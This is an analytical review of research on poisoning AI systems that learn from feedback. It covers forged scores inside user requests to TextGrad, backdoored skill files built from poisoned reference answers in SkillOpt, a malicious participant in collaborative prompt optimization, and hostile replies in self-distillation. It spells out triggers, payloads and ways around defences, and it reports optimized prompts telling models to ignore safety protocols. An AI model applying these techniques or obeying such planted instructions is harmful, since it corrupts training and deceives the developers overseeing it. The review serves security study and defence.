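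In *Does On-Policy Distillation for Safety Pose Backdoor Risks?*, Luo, Qi and colleagues (2026), who are not the group behind the feedback-conditional policy, found that an attack with few poisoned prompts can still succeed if training repeats them enough times. They trained a 3-billion-parameter student on 1,000 clean prompts and ten that contained the trigger. The attack almost never worked after eight passes through the data, but it worked 67% of the time after sixteen. Across their main experiments, the students gave harmful answers to fewer than 5% of harmful requests without the trigger, a lower rate than before training, so a developer who ran an ordinary safety test would have concluded that the training had gone well.

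These results show that token-level distillation can transfer a conditional behaviour from very few examples. They are weaker evidence about what users could do, because a backdoored teacher is built to respond to its trigger, and all of Fu and colleagues' teachers did so at least 85% of the time. A user has to induce the behaviour in a model without a backdoor, one conversation at a time, and Kleine Buening and colleagues made only two passes through their logged data.

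### What the update can reach

The one-sample estimate directly adjusts the probabilities of only the tokens that appear in the recorded answer. If the model would name Fernleaf once in 10,000 answers, an attacker would have to ask about 10,000 times to get one answer that could be reinforced. The attacker could tell the model to write the name, as Tay's users did, but the update would then mainly affect answers to prompts that ask for the name.

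It is much easier to discourage something the model does often. If a user objected to every safety warning, the words of those warnings would get negative advantages, and the lost probability would go mostly to alternatives that were already likely. By this reasoning, the method is most exposed to attacks that remove a habit, such as adding a caveat or refusing a request, or that make the model favor one option it already uses over another. Planting an exact string that the model would never otherwise write should be much harder.

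This protection depends on the implementation. The logged conversations that Kleine Buening and colleagues used contain answers by GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4, so training directly adjusted the probabilities of tokens that the trained model had not written. Someone who contributed whole conversations to such a dataset could write the answers as well as the replies. Hübotter and colleagues compare the teacher and the policy on about 100 of the policy's most probable tokens at each position, not only on the one it wrote. Luo, Qi and colleagues found that this kind of comparison usually transferred backdoors sooner than an estimate that used only the sampled token.

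The choice of divergence matters even more. *Reinforcement Learning from Rich Feedback with Distributional DAgger* proposes a loss that can train the policy on answers the teacher writes. Suppose the policy gives a token a probability of 0.0001 and the teacher, after reading the message, gives it 0.9. Under the usual loss, the push on that token is proportional to the policy's probability and comes to about 0.001. Under the proposed loss, the push is the difference between the two probabilities, about 0.9, which is nearly 800 times as large. The proposed loss has better guarantees when the feedback is useful, but if the feedback is hostile, it would let the attacker teach the policy things it would almost never have tried.

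### How fast one user can move a model

To test personalisation, Kleine Buening and colleagues had Qwen3-8B play a user who liked concise, casual and beginner-friendly summaries. Qwen3-4B wrote the summaries and was trained on the user's reactions. A judge preferred the trained model's summaries to the original model's more than 85% of the time after 50 interactions, and more than 95% of the time after 200. Training used batches of 16, so 50 interactions amount to about three updates and 200 to about twelve.

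The judge was also Qwen3-8B and was given the same description of the user, so the policy was learning to produce responses that the model grading it would score highly. The preferences concerned style, which the policy could already vary. The test did not include teaching it a false claim or a trigger.

Every reply in this experiment came from one user who always wanted the same thing, so the poisoning rate was 100%. An attacker on a shared product would have far less influence. A 100% rate is realistic for a model that adapts to one person, but that user would mostly be attacking themselves. The danger in that case comes from other people's text that the user pastes in.

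Two further tests are relevant to how long a planted preference might last. When the simulated user's taste reversed after 250 interactions, the model soon adapted to the new one. When three compatible preferences were introduced in turn, for 500 interactions each, the model kept the earlier ones while learning the later ones. Users who notice a planted habit and complain could therefore probably train it away, but a habit that conflicts with nobody's wishes would be more likely to stay.

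### Why robustness to noise doesn't stop an attacker

The method is robust to irrelevant messages. In one example, a user asks for an email to a teammate and then asks for 27 × 4. The second message is unrelated to the email, and the advantages of the email's tokens are close to zero. Kleine Buening and colleagues found the same pattern in their other examples with unrelated follow-ups, apart from some weakly positive values on tokens where the model had been uncertain. Training on a random sample of conversations, without selecting for useful feedback, still raised Qwen3-8B's AlpacaEval score from 49.3% to 50.7%.

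They also acknowledge that the method "does not by itself distinguish between benign and adversarial learning signals". Their theory helps to explain why. Under idealised assumptions about users and models, they show that the average advantage of an answer equals the user's reward from it minus a normalising term. The method therefore trains the model to satisfy whoever is typing, including an attacker, who counts as a user with unusual preferences.

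Suppose the model names Fernleaf in 10,000 answers. The users' replies to 9,900 of them concern something else and give that token an advantage of zero. The other 100 replies each give it an advantage of either +3.0 or −3.0. If the signs are random noise, the total would typically be around 30 in either direction (3.0 × √100). If one attacker writes all 100 replies so that every sign is positive, the total is +300.

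The 9,900 irrelevant replies don't counteract the attack, because the method learns almost nothing from them. They lower the average advantage from 3.0 to 0.03, but it stays positive. To cancel it, the honest replies would need an average advantage of about −0.03, and users who don't mind hearing about Fernleaf have no reason to write replies that would produce one. Updates on other topics might still disturb the planted preference by accident.

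The attack takes work, because if the probability that an answer names the app is 0.02, the attacker would have to ask about 5,000 times to get 100 answers that name it.

Selecting useful feedback could increase an attacker's share of the training data. Kleine Buening and colleagues got their best results from a dataset that kept only roughly 3% of the original conversations, those in which the user seems dissatisfied or asks for a correction. An attacker can make every message look like a correction. If 0.1% of all conversations were hostile, and the selection kept all of those but only 3% of the honest ones, hostile conversations would make up 3.2% of the training data.

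Researchers who analyse self-distillation usually assume that the feedback helps. *Distributional DAgger*'s central assumption is that the teacher, which has read the feedback, must earn at least as much reward on average as the policy that hasn't. An attacker can leave that average intact and still make the teacher worse on one kind of question. *Can Vision-Language Models Stay Helpful When Facing Implicit Risks?* (2026) similarly argues that giving the teacher a wrong account of what a user intends would do more than add label noise, because the student could systematically learn the wrong safety boundary.

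One response is to stop trusting the teacher's reading of the feedback. Li, Nijkamp and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Language Feedback via Variational Policy Distillation*, warn that noisy critiques can make the teacher's guidance counterproductive. Besides the student, they train the teacher to tell successful attempts from failed ones when the critique is in its prompt. If a critique misled the teacher about a program, the program's tests would then provide a correction. No test can establish which note-taking app a model should recommend, so the approach offers little help with open-ended chat. Kleine Buening and colleagues suggest adding principles to the second prompt to guide how the model interprets feedback, but they didn't test this. A principle against harmful requests would also not obviously exclude a request to favour one brand.

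### OpenClaw-RL puts a judge in between

OpenClaw is a personal agent with access to its user's files and online accounts. *OpenClaw-RL* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that trains the model behind such an agent while people use it. A judge model reads the agent's action and what happened next, which may be a user's reply or the output of a tool. It gives a score of +1, −1 or 0 and, if it finds a useful correction, writes a hint of one to three sentences. The teacher is the model being trained, with the hint but not the raw reply added to its prompt. The loss combines the score with the distillation signal from the hint.

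This step produces no hint from replies that contain no correction. Long quotations, odd formatting and rare trigger strings are also unlikely to survive a short paraphrase, which should weaken the quoting effect that Kara and Ersoy observed. These are inferences from the design, since Wang and colleagues did not test hostile users.

A plausible request would still get through. The judge's instructions call for a concrete, actionable hint, and "recommend Fernleaf to people who want a note-taking app" is both. They don't tell the judge to check whether the user is honest or whether the correction would be good for anyone else. The judge is also a new target, because the system pastes the full reply into its prompt, and an instruction injected in that reply could dictate the hint or the score.

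Wang and colleagues wrote stricter rules for an agent that solves maths problems with tools. Each hint must be one short sentence that doesn't quote or paraphrase the tool's output and contains no numbers or code found only in that output. The rules are meant to keep answers from leaking, but a judge that followed them would probably also block a planted web address. They would be hard to apply to personal preferences, because a hint to stop using bold text has to paraphrase the user's request.

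Other parts of the system limit the size of an update. In the personal-agent experiments, the difference in log probability could not exceed 1, so the 3.0 from the Fernleaf example would become 1.0. The distillation loss also covers only the policy's four most probable tokens at each position, and a token with a probability of 0.02 may not be among them. Luo, Qi and colleagues tested a similar limit against backdoored teachers and found that it delayed the backdoor's transfer but did not reliably prevent it.

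When there are several candidate hints, the system picks the one that leaves the teacher closest to the policy's existing preferences. If all the hints come from one hostile reply, the system would pick the least disruptive one, which may also be the hardest to notice.

The score gives an attacker a second way to influence training, even without a hint. If a user thanks the agent and moves on, the action scores +1, which reinforces the whole answer, much as a thumbs-up vote would. In tests with simulated users, scores alone worked better than hints alone. The model learned a user's preferences after an average of 14.1 sessions with scores, 29.7 with hints and 10.3 with both.

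Those figures come from a simulated student, teaching assistant and teacher who shared one model. When each had a separate model, learning took longer, averaging 15.0 sessions with both signals. Wang and colleagues suspect that the three users' aims were linked. Sharing a model therefore doesn't always dilute one user's influence, and a hostile user whose aims fit with everyone else's might benefit too.

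Tool outputs give people who never talk to the agent a way to influence its training. The judge is instructed to treat a successful, error-free output as a sign that the action worked and deserves a positive score. If text on a web page led the agent to do something its user hadn't asked for, and the action ran without an error, the judge could well reward it. Existing security research on OpenClaw doesn't establish how serious this risk is. *Your Agent, Their Asset* (2026) reports high success rates across 12 attack scenarios on a live installation, but those attacks poisoned the agent's stored knowledge, identity and skills. The agent ran on commercial models such as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, with no training loop to corrupt.

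*Environmental Feedback Modeling Matters* (2026) describes a newer method for agents in which the teacher reads the environment's feedback and the policy also learns to predict that feedback from the preceding actions. An instruction hidden in a tool's output could therefore both influence the teacher's preferences and become text that the policy learns to produce.

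## Fake feedback in automatic prompt optimization

Researchers have directly measured attacks on automatic prompt optimization. A prompt optimizer uses feedback to rewrite the system prompt instead of changing the model's weights. The system prompt is the set of standing instructions that a developer places before every conversation.

### How a prompt optimizer works

A widely used example is TextGrad, which Yuksekgonul, Bianchi and colleagues (2024), in *TextGrad*, describe as a loop of four steps:

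1. The target model answers a small batch of questions under the current system prompt.
2. An evaluator assesses each answer. It can be a program that checks the result, a reward model, or a language model told to find faults.
3. A language model reads the system prompt, the question, the answer and the assessment, and writes a criticism of the system prompt.
4. Another call to a language model takes the criticisms from the whole batch and rewrites the prompt.

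The name compares these criticisms to gradients, the numbers that show how to adjust each weight in ordinary training. In one test, GPT-4o wrote the feedback and GPT-3.5 answered the questions, three per round for twelve rounds. After each round, the researchers tried the new prompt on separate validation questions and adopted it only if it did better. GPT-3.5's accuracy at counting objects rose from 77.8% to 91.9% with a prompt that told it to list every item with its quantity before adding up.

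The comparison with gradients can mislead anyone trying to predict the effect of bad data. In *Textual Gradients are a Flawed Metaphor for Automatic Prompt Optimization*, Melcer, Chen and colleagues (2025) gave an optimizer wrong reference answers on three sets of hard problems and found no significant loss of accuracy compared with correct ones. They attribute this to optimization mostly teaching general habits, such as reasoning step by step, and rarely lessons from individual questions. The wrong answers were not part of a planned attack, unlike the poisoned reference answers researchers have used against agents that write their own skill files.

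A single false sentence can still end up in the prompt. In one run on logic puzzles, the critic stated that all three characters in a puzzle were telling the truth, although one character's status was impossible to determine. The next piece of feedback generalised this into the false claim that such puzzles always have definite answers, and the final prompt strongly discouraged the model from answering "unknown". Because the model had been answering "unknown" too often, the instruction improved accuracy and would have passed a validation test.

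### Harmful requests and hijacked scores

*Are My Optimized Prompts Compromised?* (Zhao, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) studies a developer who optimizes a system prompt on customers' requests and might leave those requests unread for privacy reasons. The attacker can submit requests and, in some experiments, control the scores, but can't change the model's weights or the optimizer's code.

GPT-4.1 was both the target model and the optimizer. The researchers split the harmful requests in HarmBench into 100 for training and 300 for testing. They started from a one-line prompt telling the model to be a helpful assistant, then ran TextGrad for 50 steps with ten requests per step. A reward model scored the answers for helpfulness, and the optimizer's task was to raise that score.

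Attack success rate here means the share of test requests that got a harmful answer. The researchers measured it after every step and reported

ΔASR = max(ASR₁, …, ASR₅₀) − ASR₀,

the highest rate at any step minus the rate at the start.

| What the attacker controls | Score used | ASR at start | Highest ASR | ΔASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Requests only | Helpfulness | 0.07 | 0.05 | −0.02 |
| Requests only | A different reward model | 0.08 | 0.24 | 0.16 |
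| Requests only | Correctness | 0.08 | 0.27 | 0.18 |
| The score itself | Harmfulness | 0.07 | 0.54 | 0.48 |
| The score itself, with the Trace optimizer | Harmfulness | 0.08 | 0.53 | 0.45 |
| Requests with fake feedback | Helpfulness | 0.07 | 0.30 | 0.23 |
| Requests with fake feedback | Correctness | 0.08 | 0.56 | 0.48 |
| Fake feedback, with 10% of the data poisoned | Helpfulness | 0.08 | 0.18 | 0.10 |
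| Fake feedback, with the highlighting defence | Helpfulness | 0.07 | 0.15 | 0.07 |

(Some changes differ by 0.01 from the other columns because of rounding.)

Harmful requests alone made the system slightly safer. After the first batch, the optimizer rewrote the prompt to put safety first, although its instructions mentioned only helpfulness. Even the worst of the 50 prompts allowed fewer harmful answers than the original. Zhao and colleagues suspected that the helpfulness score was also rewarding harmlessness, so they tried two scores that separate helpfulness from harmlessness more strictly. With these scores, the attack success rate increased by 0.16 and 0.18, without any false feedback. A developer could therefore create much of the vulnerability by choosing a score that ignores safety.

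Next, the researchers gave the attacker control of the score, as might happen if a developer bought scores from a compromised outside service. The optimizer still had instructions to increase helpfulness, but the number it received measured harmfulness. The highest attack success rate was 54%, under a prompt that told the model to ignore its internal safety protocols. The result was similar with a second optimizer, described in *Trace is the Next AutoDiff*, which can rewrite code as well as prompts.

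### Forging a score inside a request

The fake-feedback attack needs no access to the scoring system. The attacker adds a made-up score to the end of each request, in the format the optimizer uses for feedback. The attacker gives high scores to requests likely to produce a harmful answer and low scores to the others, and can find out which requests are likely to do so by sending them to the public product and reading the replies.

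Suppose the model answers one dangerous request in a batch and refuses another. If the first request carries a fake score of 10 and the second a fake score of 0, the optimizer may rewrite the prompt to encourage answering, since answering appears to earn points. The most harmful prompt from this experiment contained an instruction to minimise refusals.

Fake feedback raised the change in attack success rate from −0.02 to 0.23 with the helpfulness score, and from 0.18 to 0.48 with the correctness score. With the correctness score, an attacker who could only write requests did as much damage as one who fully controlled the score.

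The attack works because the request and the feedback reach the optimizer as one piece of text. In TextGrad's published template, the optimizer's prompt contains the system prompt, the user's input, the model's output and the feedback, separated only by written tags. A batch puts several such conversations in the same prompt. The template includes a warning that feedback may be noisy, but not that a user may have written some of it. Zhao and colleagues attribute the attack's success to confusion about where one item ends and the next begins.

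Tags may be weak evidence of who wrote a text. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, found that language models infer authorship more from how a text sounds than from the tags around it. The optimizer also doesn't seem to have compared the fake scores, which were 10 or 0, with the real helpfulness scores, which averaged about 0.6.

Average helpfulness during optimization was 0.57 with the attack and 0.61 without it, and Zhao and colleagues suggest that developers could treat such a shortfall as a warning. But the starting score was 0.55, so a developer with no clean run for comparison would have seen an improvement. Reading the prompt would probably be a better way to detect the attack, since an instruction to minimise refusals is easy to recognise, although a prompt that favoured one brand might not look suspicious.

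### The highlighting defence

Zhao and colleagues' defence puts tags around each user request, so that the optimizer can treat any score inside them as part of the request. The tags reduced the change in attack success rate from 0.23 to 0.07 and brought average helpfulness back to 0.61. However, the worst prompt still allowed harmful answers to 15% of test requests, about twice the starting rate.

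The researchers tested the defence only against the basic attack with the helpfulness score, not with the correctness score, under which fake feedback did the most damage. The defence also couldn't help against a hijacked score, because that score arrives through the genuine feedback channel.

They also did not test an attacker who knows about the defence and writes a closing tag into the request, so that the fake score appears to come after the request. Hines, Lopez and colleagues (2024) had already described this weakness in *Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks With Spotlighting*. They found that marking the start and end of a document roughly halved the success of prompt injection against GPT-3.5, but advised against relying on such markers because an attacker who learned the system prompt could insert their own. Hines also co-authored the highlighting defence.

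*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested spotlighting, a similar defence, on AI agents. A fixed set of attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time, but attacks tuned to the defence succeeded more than 95% of the time. The drop from 0.23 to 0.07 is therefore weak evidence of how highlighting would perform against an attacker who adapts to it.

### How far the numbers carry over

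Taking the maximum over 50 steps favours the attacker. Zhao and colleagues chose it because a developer could stop at any step, but a developer would normally deploy the last prompt or the best-scoring one, and neither need be the most harmful. The maximum also picks up chance variation. If all 50 prompts had a true attack success rate of 7%, each measurement on 300 requests would have a standard error of

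√(0.07 × 0.93 / 300) ≈ 0.015.

If the measurements were independent, the highest of the 50 would typically be about 0.10, which gives a ΔASR of 0.03 even with no attack. The real measurements reuse the same test requests, so chance probably adds less than that. Chance can't explain the ΔASRs of 0.23 and 0.48, but it could explain a noticeable part of those of 0.07 and 0.10.

Another problem is that the 0.10 result, from the experiment closest to real use, has no matching baseline. In that experiment, 90% of the requests came from a mostly harmless dataset, so a batch of ten would contain about one poisoned request. Zhao and colleagues compare the result with the −0.02 from the run without fake feedback, but every request in that run was harmful, which led the optimizer to add instructions that put safety first. An optimizer that saw mostly harmless requests might not have added them. Without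 a run on the same mixture of requests but with no fake feedback, it is unclear how much of the 0.10 came from the attack.

Both the real and the fake feedback in these experiments were numbers, which the optimizer turned into written criticism. The researchers did not test fake written critiques, which could ask for specific changes to the prompt. That might make them more effective or easier to spot.

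Zhao and colleagues used one version of GPT-4.1 in both roles in all their experiments, and they tried the fake-feedback attack only on TextGrad. Results could differ for newer optimizers such as GEPA, which *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026) describes as a process of reflection and evolution. Zhao and colleagues also don't report using TextGrad's validation step. That step might have rejected some of the harmful prompts if the validation requests were clean and the scores genuine, at least when the score penalised harmful answers.

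### A malicious partner in collaborative optimization

*CPInj* (Liao, Zamanlooy and colleagues, 2026) attacks a version of TextGrad that lets organizations improve a prompt together without sharing their data. Several hospitals, for example, could each optimize a prompt on their own records and send only the prompt to a central server. The server summarizes the prompts into one and sends it back for the next round.

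In the main experiments, one of three participants was malicious. The attacker used TextGrad itself to write a poisoned prompt, but replaced the usual goal of better answers with six others. These included causing a single subtle mistake in each answer, resembling the shared prompt, surviving the server's summary and looking harmless to a detector. The two honest participants kept optimizing as usual for three rounds of four steps each.

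The shared prompt became less accurate in all 15 combinations of model and task, by an average of 22 percentage points:

| Task | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition maths (AMC and AIME) | 67% → 64% | 82% → 44% | 79% → 75% |
| Maths forum problems | 45% → 21% | 47% → 41% | 44% → 26% |
| LiveBench maths | 33% → 18% | 71% → 55% | 67% → 42% |
| Logic (FOLIO) | 77% → 51% | 77% → 59% | 71% → 65% |
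| Biomedical questions (PubMedQA) | 71% → 51% | 72% → 17% | 81% → 18% |

Liao and colleagues define attack success rate as the share of questions that the model answered correctly with the original task prompt and incorrectly with the final one. It ranged from 10% to 89%, but these figures aren't comparable with those of Zhao and colleagues. The drops in accuracy are better evidence than the attack success rate, because any change of prompt turns some right answers into wrong ones. Under an older attack, for example, GPT-4o's accuracy on the forum problems rose from 45% to 49%, yet the attack success rate was still 6%.

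The attack still lowered accuracy on PubMedQA when only one of 15 participants was malicious, though by less. Accuracy under attack also depended on the number of optimization rounds. With GPT-4o-mini, accuracy on PubMedQA was 59% after three rounds, 21% after five and 60% after ten, compared with 75% to 77% without an attack.

CPInj supports part of Zhao and colleagues' conclusion. In both studies, an attacker who could add text to the optimization loop made the resulting prompt worse without changing the model's weights. CPInj also shows that a planted instruction can survive rewriting by honest participants. This result is based on the final prompt rather than the worst intermediate one. But the malicious participant submits a finished prompt rather than forged feedback on answers, so CPInj can't confirm that optimizers mistake users' text for feedback, or that attacks through feedback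 are more dangerous than attacks through requests.

Defences worked unevenly here too. Liao and colleagues tried four detectors that examine each participant's prompt before the server combines them. Accuracy often improved but seldom returned to normal, and with Gemini on competition maths, it was 27% with one detector, compared with 44% with no defence. In their own method, the server compares the combined prompt with the original task description and removes anything that doesn't serve the task. With GPT-4o, this restored accuracy on PubMedQA from 51% to 72%, but on the forum problems it recovered only one of the 24 points lost. When the attacker also optimized the poisoned prompt to survive this cleaning, accuracy on PubMedQA fell to 49%.

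## Poisoned reference answers in agents that write their own skill files

Forged scores work on a prompt optimizer because it treats a user's text as real feedback. An attacker can also corrupt genuine feedback by supplying wrong reference answers. This threatens agents that keep a skill file of procedures and advice to read before every task. Some systems write this file automatically by having a model criticize the agent's past attempts. If the reference answers are wrong, that trusted model may write the harmful criticism itself. Koh, Lee and colleagues measured this attack in *When Feedback Becomes a Backdoor*.

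### How SkillOpt edits a skill file

The attack targets SkillOpt, a system that Yang, Gong and colleagues (2026) introduced in *SkillOpt*. The agent's weights stay fixed, and the file improves in repeated steps:

1. The agent attempts a batch of training tasks with the current file, and the system compares its answers with reference answers.
2. A second model, the analyst, reads the attempts in small groups, explains what went wrong or right, and proposes edits to the file.
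3. The system merges the proposals, ranks them and keeps only a few. In the attack experiments, the limit fell from four edits per step to two during training.
4. The system applies the surviving edits together and tests the resulting candidate file on separate validation tasks. The candidate replaces the current file only if it scores higher.

After each pass through the training data, a "slow update" can also write longer-term lessons into a part of the file that edits from individual steps can't change.

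Developers have reason to adopt the method, which raised GPT-5.5's average score across six benchmarks from 58.8% to 82.3%. The finished files are short, at roughly 300 to 2,000 tokens, and work outside the system that produced them. A skill file for spreadsheet tasks, trained in OpenAI's coding agent Codex, raised the score of Anthropic's Claude Code from 22.1% to 81.8%. A planted rule could presumably transfer between agents in the same way, although Koh and colleagues did not test this.

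### From a wrong answer to a working backdoor

The attacker contributes tasks and reference answers to a dataset, as anyone might to a shared benchmark, and has no access to the models, the optimizer or the skill file. One poisoned example uses a question about which novelist a magazine called the king of the techno-thriller. The attacker puts a trigger, a code in brackets, before the question and replaces the correct answer, Tom Clancy, with the payload, a fixed two-word phrase.

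When the agent answers "Tom Clancy", the system marks it wrong. After several such failures, the analyst may conclude that questions with the code require the phrase, which is correct according to the reference answers. Melcer and colleagues found that wrong reference answers did little harm to a prompt optimizer, but those errors had no common pattern. The wrong answers here all support the same rule.

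Koh and colleagues traced the planted rule through eight stages:

1. **Recognition:** the analyst's critique mentions the link between the trigger and the payload.
2. **Exact proposal:** a proposed edit names both the trigger, or its family, and the exact payload.
3. **Merging:** the edit remains after the system combines proposals from different groups of tasks.
4. **Ranking:** the edit is among the few that fit within the limit.
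5. **Candidate:** the edit appears in the candidate file.
6. **Adoption:** the candidate beats the current file on the validation tasks.
7. **Retention:** the rule is still in the file when training ends.
8. **Activation:** an agent using the file produces the payload on new tasks with the trigger, but not on clean ones.

The last two stages do not always occur together. In one spreadsheet run with a different attack, a general version of the planted rule stayed in the final file but never changed the agent's behaviour.

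### The attack on short answers

The attack succeeded on SearchQA, a set of trivia questions with search results attached. Koh and colleagues used 400 training questions, 30% of them poisoned, and kept the validation questions clean. GPT-5.6 Luna served as both agent and analyst. The rule passed every stage in all three runs, which used different random seeds. The agent gave the payload on all 200 new questions with the trigger and on none of 200 clean questions. In one run, the researchers deleted the rule, and the payload disappeared with no change in clean accuracy.

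Only one poisoned run had a matching unpoisoned run. The agent answered 169 of 200 clean test questions correctly with the poisoned skill file and 171 with the unpoisoned one. A developer looking at accuracy would have seen nothing wrong, but a single pair of runs can't rule out a drop in accuracy of a few percentage points.

The attacker did not control how widely the rule applied, because the system chose the rule's wording. The researchers tested each file with two new codes that shared the trigger's code word but had different numbers. In one run, the file named only the original code, and the new codes triggered the backdoor on 1 of 400 questions. In another, the file described the whole family of codes, and the new ones triggered the backdoor every time. In the third, one new code triggered it on 106 of 200 questions and the other on 131 of 200. A tester who guessed a trigger approximately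 would therefore have found the backdoor in some files and missed it in others. In two of the three runs, the rule was in the protected part of the file, where ordinary edits could not remove it.

The choice of payload also helped the attack, since the phrase repeated a word from the trigger and sounded like a natural reply to it. The researchers tried three other constructions three times each, all with an unrelated code as the payload. Only one of those nine runs ended with an exact rule in the final file. In most of the others, the file mentioned the trigger but not what the attacker wanted the agent to say.

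More poisoned examples did not always help the attack. Koh and colleagues tried 16 combinations of training-set size and poisoning rate, with one run each, and the system adopted an exact rule in 12. It did so in every run with a poisoning rate of 20% or 30%. At lower rates, it adopted the rule with five poisoned examples among 50 but not with 20 among 200. Chance matters because the analyst's wording varies and the rule has to appear in a candidate that happens to win.

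### What poisoned validation answers add

The analyst never sees the validation references, so it can't learn the rule from them. They affect only which candidate the system adopts. Koh and colleagues separated learning from selection by keeping the training set at 100 questions, ten of them poisoned, and varying the number of poisoned validation references.

| Poisoned validation references | Exact rule proposed in a candidate | Rule adopted and kept |
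|---|---|---|
| 0 of 100 | Yes | No |
| 5 of 100 | Yes | Yes |
| 10 of 100 | Yes | Yes |
| 20 of 100 | Yes | Yes |

Each row is a single run, so the table shows that poisoned validation data can help a rule win but not how much poison it takes. Such data isn't necessary, since the three main SearchQA runs succeeded without it.

The scores in the 10% run show how the validation test can favour a worse file. The winning candidate scored 77 out of 100, matching the poisoned reference answers on all ten poisoned questions and the correct answers on 67 of the 90 clean ones. The file it replaced had scored 70. Without the rule, that file presumably matched none of the poisoned answers. If so, all 70 of its points came from clean questions, three more than its replacement earned on them.

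A simple calculation gives the size of this advantage. Let v be the share of poisoned validation questions, and let a and a′ be the current file's and the candidate's accuracy on the clean ones. If only the candidate contains the rule, and it always works, the candidate wins when

v + (1 − v)a′ > (1 − v)a, or a − a′ < v / (1 − v).

With 5% of the validation questions poisoned, the candidate can be up to about 5 percentage points worse on clean questions and still win. With 10% it can be 11 points worse, and with 20% it can be 25 points worse.

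### The carrier effect

SkillOpt accepts a candidate only if it raises the validation score. If the validation questions are clean, a rule that applies only to triggered questions shouldn't change that score, yet the rule was accepted in the three main runs. One reason is that SkillOpt accepts or rejects all the edits in a candidate together, so a useful edit can carry a neutral one into the file, which Koh and colleagues call the carrier effect.

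They tested it on 40 clean validation questions that the agent had answered inconsistently. They first removed wording from the planted rule that affected ordinary answers, then evaluated four versions of the file ten times each against a passing score of 0.175.

| Version of the skill file | Average score | Passed validation |
|---|---|---|
| Original file | 0.1700 | 3 of 10 times |
| With the planted rule | 0.1700 | 3 of 10 times |
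| With a useful edit | 0.3725 | 10 of 10 times |
| With both | 0.3775 | 10 of 10 times |

The useful edit accounted for almost all the improvement, and the planted rule neither helped nor hurt. In a repeat of the test with useful edits from a real training step, the pass rate of a file with the planted rule rose from five in ten to nine in ten.

A rule can also get into the skill file by chance. In the second row of the table, a neutral rule passed three times in ten without any help, because the agent's answers vary from one evaluation to the next. If an analyst proposed such a rule at five separate steps, with the same chance of passing each time, the probability of it passing at least once would be 1 − 0.7⁵, or 83%. This probably overestimates the chance in ordinary use, because the researchers chose questions with unstable answers and a passing score close to the original file's average.

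The carrier effect is strongest when the system still has much to learn, because useful edits are common then. But the opportunities may be few, since Yang and colleagues report that their finished files contained only one to four accepted edits.

Koh and colleagues suggest retesting a candidate with each edit left out, but did not try it. On clean validation data, this test could reject an edit that contributes nothing. If the validation references were also poisoned, the planted rule would appear to be among the most useful edits in the file.

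### Why the attack failed on spreadsheets

The second benchmark, SpreadsheetBench, asks the agent to edit a workbook according to written instructions. The attacker added a trigger to the instructions and changed the reference workbook so that one extra cell contained a fixed phrase. The attack counted as successful only if the agent wrote that phrase and also completed the original task. The researchers poisoned 20 of 80 training tasks, but the attack never activated on 120 triggered workbooks across three runs. When they also poisoned 10 of the 40 validation tasks, the final skill file still did not contain an exact rule.

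The analyst had all the information it needed to write an exact rule, because the trigger, the phrase and the cell's address appeared in all 144 groups of attempts that contained poisoned tasks. But its instructions were to write general edits and not to copy task-specific values such as cell addresses and expected values. In three sampled groups, it produced no exact rule under these instructions. When the researchers allowed it to keep values that recurred across several workbooks, it produced an exact rule in each.

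That change exposed a second obstacle, the limit on edits. In two of three full runs with the new instruction, the analyst proposed an exact rule at all eight steps, but the rule never reached a candidate file. Merging dropped it at one of those 16 steps, and ranking removed it at the other 15. The ranking instructions favour general principles over edits tied to particular cases. In the third run, the system often skipped ranking because there were so few proposals. The rule entered the file and worked on 32 of 40 triggered workbooks, although the agent also completed the original task on only 21. Koh and colleagues don't count this as a successful attack, because they had changed the system to let the rule through.

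These results don't show that spreadsheet tasks are inherently safer than trivia questions. The spreadsheet runs had eight update steps, compared with 40 for SearchQA, and the researchers switched off the slow update, which wrote the planted rule in two of the three successful SearchQA runs. The failed attack may also have done some harm. Agents trained on poisoned references completed 76 of 120 clean tasks, compared with 88 for agents trained on unpoisoned references, although a gap of that size could be due to chance.

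The researchers also discarded some apparent successes from an early test in which the agent could read experiment files containing the target phrase. The activations disappeared once each task ran in an isolated workspace.

### What a summarizing critic lets through

The analyst on SpreadsheetBench blocked the attack by generalizing. That step was designed to keep the skill file from filling up with details of individual tasks rather than to stop attacks, and it can also remove legitimate rules, such as a company's requirement that totals always go in a particular cell. The SearchQA analyst had nearly the same instruction but kept the two-word payload. The merging step favours patterns that recur, which would include a trigger that appears in 30% of the examples.

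Generalizing is therefore most likely to stop attacks that depend on an exact string. An attacker who wanted a general bias, such as a preference for one supplier or a habit of skipping a check, would need the kind of rule that the analyst is supposed to write. Koh and colleagues did not test such an attack, but experiments on other systems suggest that it could work.

In *OEP*, Wang, Lou and colleagues (2026) gave agents unusual problems with correct solutions whose methods would fail on most other problems. They added warnings of severe consequences for anyone who used a different method. When the agents reflected on these cases, they turned the unusual method into a general rule. With GPT-4o, accuracy on school maths problems fell from 91% to 40%. The attack success rate was 59% with the warnings and 15% without them. The attack had little effect when the planted cases made up only a small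 part of what the agent reflected on.

SkillOpt's validation test would probably reject a rule that cut accuracy by half if the validation data were clean. It would be less likely to catch a bias that left the score unchanged, especially if the bias came with a useful edit.

In *SkillPoison* (2026), Zhang, He and colleagues exploit generalization more directly. They select real records of successful tasks in which the target behaviour was appropriate, and attach notes crediting that behaviour for the success. The system then learns the behaviour without the conditions that made it appropriate. They report an attack success rate of 95.7%. However, their attacker can choose and annotate the records the system learns from, which an ordinary user usually can't do.

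An agent that overgeneralizes from what users say can weaken its own safeguards without any attacker. Xu, Du and colleagues (2026), in *When Routine Chats Turn Toxic*, simulated everyday conversations with the personal agent OpenClaw and scored the changes to its stored files for risks such as acting without confirmation. With GPT-5.4, the changes scored 5.5 after ordinary conversations and between 5.0 and 6.0 after versions with one injected instruction. One cause of the risk in ordinary conversations was that the agent recorded temporary requests as permanent preferences.

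### Attacks through an agent's own records

Most related attacks corrupt the records of what an agent did, not the answers used to judge it. In *Query-Only Backdoor Attacks on Self-Evolving Skills via Trajectory Poisoning* (2026), Luo, Wang and Shu attack the agent only by sending it requests. Each request includes examples of when to perform an extra action and when not to, and asks the agent to state the rule before acting. The agent's record then contains both the rule and a demonstration of it. With one batch of 40 records, half of them triggered, the attack worked on 45.6% of triggered tasks under SkillOpt. With five triggered records, the average success rate was still 39.4%.

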